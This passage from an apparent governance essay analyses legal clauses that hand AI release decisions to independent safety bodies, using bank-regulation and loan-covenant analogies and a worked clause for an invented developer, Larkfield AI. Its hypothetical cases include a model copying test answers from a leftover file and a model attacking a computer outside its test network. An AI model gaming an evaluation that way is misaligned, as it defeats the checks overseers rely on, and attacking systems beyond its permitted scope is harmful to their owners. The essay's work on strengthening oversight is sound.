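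That exception suits a company whose own shareholders would suffer from a bad veto. In an AI clause, it would let the board argue that its duty to shareholders required it to release a model over the safety body's objection. If a drafter has to accept such an exception, the clause should at least delay the release until a court has ruled.

### A contract with an outsider

A developer could also promise control to an investor, an insurer, a cloud provider or a safety nonprofit. Each could sue if the developer broke the promise, but some would have more useful claims than others because contract damages normally compensate the claimant's own loss. An insurer that has to pay for an accident can prove a loss, but a nonprofit that the developer ignored may have lost nothing a court can measure.

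The contract can set in advance the sum owed for a breach. Pereira explains that a large enough sum can make an investor's veto effective even if no court will order the company to obey it. But if a release is worth 500 to the developer and the agreed sum is 100, the developer can release anyway, pay the 100, and still be 400 ahead. A much larger sum may be unenforceable, because courts often refuse to enforce penalties unrelated to any plausible loss.

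The useful remedy is therefore an injunction, a court order that stops the release. Pereira warns that courts in some jurisdictions do not grant injunctions for breach of contract, so the drafter should choose a governing law that allows them. The contract should also give the safety body the right to sue in its own name.

Even a good remedy can come too late. The Moelis case took more than two years, and the Goosehead suit began in 2022 and reached its settlement ruling in June 2026. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, but the other party can ask for one only if it knows that a release is coming. Requiring the developer to give two weeks' notice of every release would give the other party time to ask.

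Some outsiders can act without going to court. A bank can stop lending after a breach, and a cloud provider could refuse to run a model that the safety body had not approved. The safety body could also hold one of two digital keys needed to release the weights. These arrangements put the burden of going to court on the developer, which makes them more reliable than a right to complain afterwards.

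### How the law takes over a failing bank

A law can transfer control without the losing party's consent. The most developed example is prompt corrective action, which the US Congress created in 1991 after regulators had let many failing savings institutions stay open and lose more money. It ties supervisors' powers to a bank's capital, roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Some of the measures are compulsory, so the law restrains lenient supervisors as well as reckless banks.

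The table shows two of the main ratios that regulators adopted after the 2008 crisis. Risk-weighting counts safer assets at less than their full value. A bank's worst ratio determines its category.

| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% | At least 5% | No special restrictions |
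| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | At least 4% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | It must file a recovery plan and limit its growth, and needs approval for acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | The supervisor must impose stronger measures, such as ordering a sale of shares or dismissing executives |
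| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | A receiver or conservator normally takes over within 90 days |

A receiver gains the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. The bank can challenge the appointment in court, but only after it has lost control. At 90 days, supervisors can choose another course if they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, conclude that it would work better.

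A hypothetical bank has assets of 1,000 and core capital of 50, a capital ratio of 5%. It writes off 25 of bad loans, so its ratio falls to 25/975, or 2.6%, and it goes straight from the best category to the second worst. If it should have written off 60, it already owes more than it owns, although its reported ratio is still above the level that requires a receiver.

Official reviews after 2008 found this weakness. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, those losses were similar to losses at failed banks that had not gone through it. The inspectors general of the banking agencies found that supervisors closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly, but that losses were still high.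 Capital usually fell only after the damage had occurred, so even a prompt transfer came too late to prevent large losses.

The 2023 failures were faster. Silicon Valley Bank owned bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose, but accounting rules let it leave most of that loss out of its regulatory capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, when regulators closed the bank. It had been in the top category, so the intermediate stages never applied.

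The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified many of the bank's problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough, and 31 findings were still open when it failed. The supervisors already had the authority to act on problems other than low capital. The Government Accountability Office later suggested that Congress consider compulsory triggers based on unsafe practices, which would apply before a bank's capital fell.

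An AI law could have the same two defects. If control passed only after an accident, it would pass too late, as it does when the trigger is a fall in capital. If a regulator could act on earlier evidence but did not have to, it might keep asking the developer for improvements while the model stayed in use. A better law would require some early action, such as a pause for outside testing, and let the regulator choose the remedy.

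Under a licence, by contrast, the developer needs permission before it acts. This protects the public even if the regulator is slow, but a slow regulator would delay harmless models too. Laws and licences are also the hardest forms to obtain and update.

| Form | Why the leadership complies | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter provision or share class | It no longer has the decisive vote | The safety body or other shareholders | The board and shareholders, with the body's consent if its class has a vote |
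| Contract | It faces an injunction, damages or loss of a service | The other party | Both parties together |
| Law or licence | It faces penalties, closure or an illegal release | The regulator | The legislature, and the regulator within limits |

For a developer that wants to bind itself now, the charter is probably the best place for the transfer. A contract can add an outside party that has a reason to enforce the transfer.

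### Why the parties may undo the clause

A developer's leaders may sincerely accept a clause and later want to escape it. For example, they might think there is a one in ten chance that a model will meet the trigger, and that losing control would then be a loss of 50 to them. Their expected loss is 5, which is less than the 8 they gain because the clause wins the trust of customers and investors, so they sign.

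Once a model meets the trigger, the leadership has already received the 8 and faces a cost of 50. It will amend the clause if doing so costs less than 50. But customers who foresee this will not trust the clause, so the developer will never get the 8. Economists call this a commitment problem, because the leadership is better off if it cannot change its mind later.

Making a clause impossible to change would also be a mistake, because some changes help everyone. Suppose waiving a breach would gain the borrower 10 and cost the lender 6. If the borrower pays the lender a fee of 8 for the waiver, each ends up 2 better off. Nobody else is affected, so there is little reason for the law to prevent it.

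Suppose a developer would gain 10 from a waiver, the members of a safety body would lose 1 in reputation, and the public would suffer expected harm of 30. The developer could offer the body 5 in research funding. Both would then gain, but the total, including the harm to the public, would be 10 − 1 − 30 = −21. Requiring the safety body's consent is therefore not enough protection if the developer can reward it for agreeing.

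Lenders have used amendments against each other in a similar way. Schloessmann's *Covenant Control* describes deals in which a company and a majority of its lenders change a loan agreement so that new debt can rank ahead of the old. The majority then exchange their loans for the new debt, which puts them ahead of the other lenders. At the mattress company Serta Simmons, more than $1 billion of debt moved ahead of the remaining lenders' loans, though only $200 million of it was new money.

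Some companies that lacked the necessary majority created one by borrowing more from friendly lenders. If those lenders hold 45 of 100 in loans, borrowing another 12 from them gives them 57 of 112, just over half. A developer could similarly issue new shares or appoint new trustees before a vote to weaken a safety clause. To prevent this, the clause should count only votes that existed well before anyone proposed the change.

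Courts may not protect lenders who lose out. In a case about the chemical company TPC Group, a bankruptcy judge wrote that no law requires lenders to "behave as Musketeers", so they must write their own protections. A federal appeals court did rule in December 2024 that Serta's exchange fell outside the exception the company had relied on, but only four and a half years after the deal.

Schloessmann still sees good reasons to let a majority amend a loan. If every lender had to agree, one could hold out for a special payment while the company failed. Strict rules can also block a useful action that nobody foresaw. Every protection against amendment therefore has a cost:

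| Protection | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Consent of the recipient | The leadership cannot remove the clause alone | The recipient can block sensible changes or bargain over them |
| Supermajority vote | A narrow majority cannot act in a hurry | A small group can keep an outdated test in force |
| Advance notice | Opponents have time to object or go to court | The parties cannot quickly repair a mistake |
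| Delay before a change takes effect | An amendment cannot free the model now under review | A badly chosen threshold continues to apply for months |
| Publication of changes and waivers | The parties cannot make a private deal | It may reveal trade secrets or dangerous technical details |

A drafter can reduce these drawbacks by making the clause easier to tighten than to loosen. Lowering a threshold from 70 to 60 could take effect at once, while raising it to 80 could require the recipient's consent and a six-month wait. Someone could abuse this by setting the threshold far too low, so even tightening the clause should require the agreement of the recipient and an outside tester.

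Waivers need the same protections as amendments, because a body that can excuse one model after another can avoid the rule without amending it, as borrowers' experience with covenant waivers suggests. An independent party, such as a regulator or a tester whom the developer cannot dismiss, should have to confirm any waiver that exposes the public to more danger. The recipient can approve a release after a proper review without this confirmation, because making that decision is its job.

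### When control should return

A clause that returns control after a new test needs to guard against a single lucky result. For example, if control passes at a score of 70, a model's true score is 71, and test results vary with a standard deviation of 3, a repeat test has a 37% chance of scoring below 70. A leadership that could order three repeats would have a 75% chance of getting at least one such score. If it needed a score below 64 to regain control, that chance would be about 3%.

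Bank law uses a similar safeguard. When a parent company guarantees an undercapitalised bank's recovery plan, the guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. An AI clause could require several low results from an outside tester before handing control back. But a model seldom loses an ability unless the developer changes it, so a lower score on an unchanged model is a reason to doubt the test.

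If a model is still capable of harm, proof that its safeguards work is a better reason to return control to the developer. The outside tester would have to try to get past the safeguards and fail. Control should then return only for the kind of release that the tester examined, because safeguards on the developer's own servers are no use if someone can download the weights and remove them. Under the clause, the developer should also lose control again if the safeguards later fail.

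A fixed period protects the developer from a recipient that never decides. But if control returns automatically after 90 days, the developer's leadership can wait, and may withhold information until the time runs out. The period should therefore start only when the recipient has the evidence it asked for. If the recipient misses the deadline, the decision could pass to a substitute reviewer instead of returning to the leadership.

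The recipient could also decide when to return control. It knows the case best, but returning control would mean giving up power and accepting blame if something went wrong, so it might wait too long. The developer should therefore be able to appeal to a reviewer with no stake in the release.

The Goosehead agreement shows that a condition for ending control can be easy to verify but a poor measure of whether the holders should still have a veto. The founders and their partners kept their special rights until they owned less than 10% of the shares. By 2022 they had sold enough to lose their voting majority, but they still controlled many of the board's decisions. That September, Laster recounts, the company made the founders' 30-year-old son its chief financial officer, and the share price fell by more than 21% in a day.

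If a clause does not provide for the return of control, each side can claim it. Suppose a model meets the trigger in March, the developer retrains it, and it scores 62 in May. The developer's leadership could argue that this is a new model over which the safety body has no authority. The body could reply that its authority covers every model built from the original. While they argue, whoever can operate the servers has the advantage, usually the developer.

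The leadership will also resist the first transfer more strongly if it might be permanent. It may delay tests or dispute a result that it would have accepted if only one release were at stake. The clause should therefore specify which models the transfer covers, what evidence ends it, and whether the recipient's conditions continue afterwards. For example, a safety body might return the release decision but still require the developer to keep its safeguards and report any failure.

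## A worked clause for one capability threshold

Larkfield AI is an invented company whose next model may be good at cyberattacks. Its largest customer will not buy the model unless Larkfield agrees to give up control of some decisions if the model can carry out half of a set of attacks. The term sheet and the numbers in the four cases are also invented.

The attacks resemble those in OpenAI's High level for cyber risk. Anterola and colleagues describe one such test, a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. They also note that developers often rely on their own private tests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Larkfield therefore leaves the tasks to an outside evaluator.

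### The term sheet

| Term | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Every new Larkfield model, from the day its main training ends (day 0). A retrained version counts as the same model. |
| Standstill | Only the staff who train and test the model may use it until the evaluator reports a valid result or day 30 ends. |
| Test | The evaluator runs 100 secret attack tasks on the final model, with its refusals switched off. |
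| Trigger | Control passes if the evaluator reports a score of 50% or more, if the chief executive declares that the model has met the threshold, or if there is no valid result by the end of day 30. |
| What passes | The power to approve wider internal use and outside release. The leadership keeps all other decisions. |
| Recipient | A panel of five people who own no Larkfield shares. Any approval needs three votes. |
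| Access | The panel and its technical staff can use the model, read all test records and interview employees in private. |
| Length | 60 days. The panel can renew its control once, for another 60. |
| Emergencies | The security officer on duty or any panel member can suspend all use of the model for 72 hours. Only the panel can extend this. |
| Disputes | A named arbitrator decides within 10 days whether control should have passed. The panel keeps it in the meantime. |
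| Amendment | Any change needs the panel's consent and takes effect 90 days later. |
| Return | Control returns when the panel's time runs out, or earlier if the panel agrees. If it passed for lack of a valid result, a later valid result that does not meet the threshold also returns it. |
| Legal form | Larkfield's charter, in the terms of a share that the panel owns. |

Sixty days is long by current standards. Dario Amodei wants US law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to improve later ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). His company, Anthropic, plans to try a 14-day wait.

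Larkfield's panel needs more access than most outside evaluators have. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, as NDTV reports, and METR has the highest. The panel needs at least as much as METR, because it has to make a decision as well as report.

Under the disputes term, delay hurts Larkfield, since customers have to wait for the arbitrator before they can use the model. Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, customers could keep using a model until a court acted. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a statement on the bill from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. He said the aim was for the US Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model that lacked sufficient safeguards, with an independent evaluator's assessment as support.

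### Case 1: the result is clearly above the threshold

The model solves 82 of the 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 88%, so there is little to argue about.

| Day | What happens | Who decides on wider use and release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training ends | Nobody, because of the standstill |
| 21 | The evaluator reports the result | The panel |
| 40 | The panel approves release to 50 vetted security firms and refuses general release | The panel |
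| 52 | The model attacks a computer outside a customer's test network, and the security officer suspends all use | The panel, but nobody can use the model for 72 hours |
| 55 | The panel extends the suspension until Larkfield fixes the fault | The panel |
| 81 | The panel renews its control | The panel |
| 141 | The panel's time runs out | The leadership |

The weakest term here is the one on the return of authority. On day 141 the leadership can release the model to everyone, even though the model is as capable as it was on day 21 and its safeguards may be no better. The leadership therefore has a reason to wait instead of improving the safeguards.

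The clause should fix this by returning control on day 141 only for kinds of release whose safeguards the evaluator has tried and failed to break. The parties would name a substitute reviewer at the start to decide on the rest. Larkfield would have to pay this second group of experts to be available and might lose sales while they worked. If a general release earned $2 million a day, a further 30-day delay would cost Larkfield $60 million.

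### Case 2: the model solves 47 of 100 tasks

The evaluator reports a score of 47% on day 24. Under the draft, from that day on the leadership decides on wider use and release, because the score is below 50%.

But the 100 tasks are only a sample of the attacks the model could attempt. The 95% interval runs from 37.5% to 56.7%, so the model's true success rate could well be above the threshold. If control passed whenever the upper end of the interval reached 50%, the panel would decide from day 24 to day 84 and could renew its control until day 144.

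Suppose the evaluator had used 400 tasks and the model had solved 188, which is also 47%. The interval would be narrower, from 42.2% to 51.9%, but its upper end would still be above 50%, so the panel would still get control. At a score of 47%, the evaluator would need about 1,070 tasks to bring the upper end below the threshold.

The next table shows how often each rule gives the wrong result for two other models, whose true success rates are 55% and 45%.

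| Control passes if | Tasks | Leadership wrongly keeps control of the 55% model | Control needlessly passes for the 45% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is at least 50% | 100 | 13% | 18% |
| The upper end is at least 50% | 100 | 0.2% | 82% |
| The score is at least 50% | 400 | 2% | 2.5% |
| The upper end is at least 50% | 400 | Less than 0.01% | 48% |

Which rule is better depends on what the mistakes cost. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives a formula for approving a manufacturing process that also works here. The leadership should keep control only if

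chance that the true rate is at least 50% ≤ cost of a needless transfer ÷ (cost of a needless transfer + cost of a missed one).

If every success rate was equally likely before the test, a model that succeeds at 47 of 100 tasks has a 28% chance of having a true success rate of 50% or more. Control should then pass if a missed transfer would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a needless one. With 188 successes in 400 tasks, the chance is 12%, and a missed transfer would have to do more than about 8 times as much harm. A needless transfer would put Larkfield through a review, while a missed one could let criminals use the model against hospitals or power companies, so the upper end is the better rule with either number of tasks.

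A 95% interval suits parties who consider a missed transfer about 39 times as bad as a needless one. If they thought it only ten times as bad, they could use an 82% interval.

Drafters can easily overlook this uncertainty. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organisation accepts an AI system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. If that score came from 9 failures in 50 trials, the interval would reach 0.31, which is above the threshold. The paper lists confidence bounds among its statistical methods but does not use them in this example.

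The trigger is the weakest term in this case. To fix it, the clause should use the upper end of the interval and specify how the evaluator calculates it. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 100 questions and found that 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the figures in these cases use. They also warn that related questions provide less information than independent ones, so the evaluator should not expand 100 tasks to 400 by writing three variations of each.

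This repair sends many more harmless models to the panel. Using more tasks reduces the number, but good tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to produce. At that price per contract, another 300 tasks would cost about $1.2 million, and realistic attacks may cost more. Giving the panel only 20 days when the score itself is below 50% would be a cheaper way to limit the burden, but the panel might then have to rush a difficult decision.

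### Case 3: the evaluation is late and then invalid

Larkfield's security team takes until day 14 to give the evaluator the model. On day 29 the evaluator reports that the model solved 44 tasks, but copied the answers to 12 of them from a file left in the test environment. Under the repair from Case 2, the leadership keeps control only if the model solves 40 tasks or fewer. Control therefore passes only if the 12 copied answers count as successes.

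The evaluator calls the result invalid, so the standstill continues and the panel takes control at the end of day 30. On day 31 the leadership goes to the arbitrator, arguing that 32 honest successes are a valid result. The arbitrator has until day 41 to rule. If he agrees with the leadership, it regains control at once. If he does not, the panel keeps control until day 48, when a new test without the file gives a score of 33 and control returns to the leadership.

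The weakest term is "valid", which the draft never defines, so the arbitrator has to invent a standard in the middle of a dispute. The parties could agree that a result is valid only if the evaluator:

- tested the final model
- switched off its refusals
- kept complete records
- found no more than five doubtful successes

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) studies how to find successes that an AI agent did not earn. One test it covers has 89 tasks. If a reviewer checked one run of each task and found no cheating, the 95% interval for the true rate of cheating would still reach about 4%, so finding no cheating in such a small test is only moderately reassuring.

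For matters the list leaves out, the parties could require the evaluator to follow the best practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union that works to improve AI testing. They should name the July 2026 edition so that a later edition cannot change the clause without their consent.

A strict definition makes invalid results more common, and each one transfers control even if the model is harmless. If each of the four conditions failed independently 5% of the time, about 19% of tests would be invalid. Only the evaluator could grant an extension, limited to one of ten days, which would leave time to repeat some of the invalid tests before the deadline.

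### Case 4: the board tries to amend the clause

On day 18, the evaluator tells both sides that the model has solved 46 of the first 80 tasks. The next day, Larkfield's board votes to raise the threshold to 70%, arguing that many of the tasks were too easy. If the panel refuses the change, the threshold stays the same and the standstill lasts until day 25, when the evaluator reports a final score of 58%. The panel then holds decision authority until day 85, or until day 145 if it renews that authority.

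But the panel might agree with the board about the tasks and consent on day 19. The amendment would then take effect on day 109, while the panel was still in control. The leadership could argue that a model that scores 58%, with an interval that reaches only 67%, no longer meets the threshold. If the arbitrator accepted this, the panel would lose control up to 36 days early.

The amendment term is the weakest here because it delays a change by a set number of days, regardless of which model is under review. Applying a higher threshold only to models whose training starts after the change takes effect would fix this. Larkfield would then have to keep the 50% threshold for this model even if that threshold was a mistake. The model would have to go through a review, but the panel could take the easy tasks into account and still approve its release.

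A ban on all changes during a test would go too far. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. OpenAI also kept much of its research on Astra paused until the work could meet a tougher security standard. Larkfield's clause should allow this kind of tightening, which could take effect at once if both the panel and the evaluator agreed.

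Larkfield should also publish the old and new wording with dates. Anthropic already does something similar for its safety plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company set a goal in February for testing its own safeguards, completed it on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. With such a record, outsiders could see that Larkfield's board voted one day after a bad preliminary result. This would cause some embarrassment, even when the board has a good reason for the change.

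### A checklist for existing clauses

1. What moves? The clause should name a decision, such as approving a release. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That may reduce the danger, but no authority has moved, and the leaders who began the pause can end it.

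2. On what evidence? Look for the test, the threshold and the treatment of doubtful results. OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A third party could check that number, but it is only loosely related to what a model could do in a cyberattack.

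3. Who certifies it? It should be someone whom the developer cannot dismiss during the test. OpenAI's proposal would have developers demonstrate that their safeguards are sufficient, so a clause based on it would need to name a judge of that demonstration.

4. Who receives control? The recipient needs access to the model, the skill to assess it and no financial stake in its release. If the recipient answers to the leadership, little has changed.

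5. Who can undo it? Check waivers, appointments and budgets as well as amendments. A leadership that can replace three of five panel members does not need to change the clause.

6. What happens if nobody acts? Work through an evaluator who never reports, a recipient who cannot agree and a term that runs out. Under Larkfield's draft, the model stays where it is if the panel cannot agree, but on day 141 the leadership can release it without anyone else's approval.
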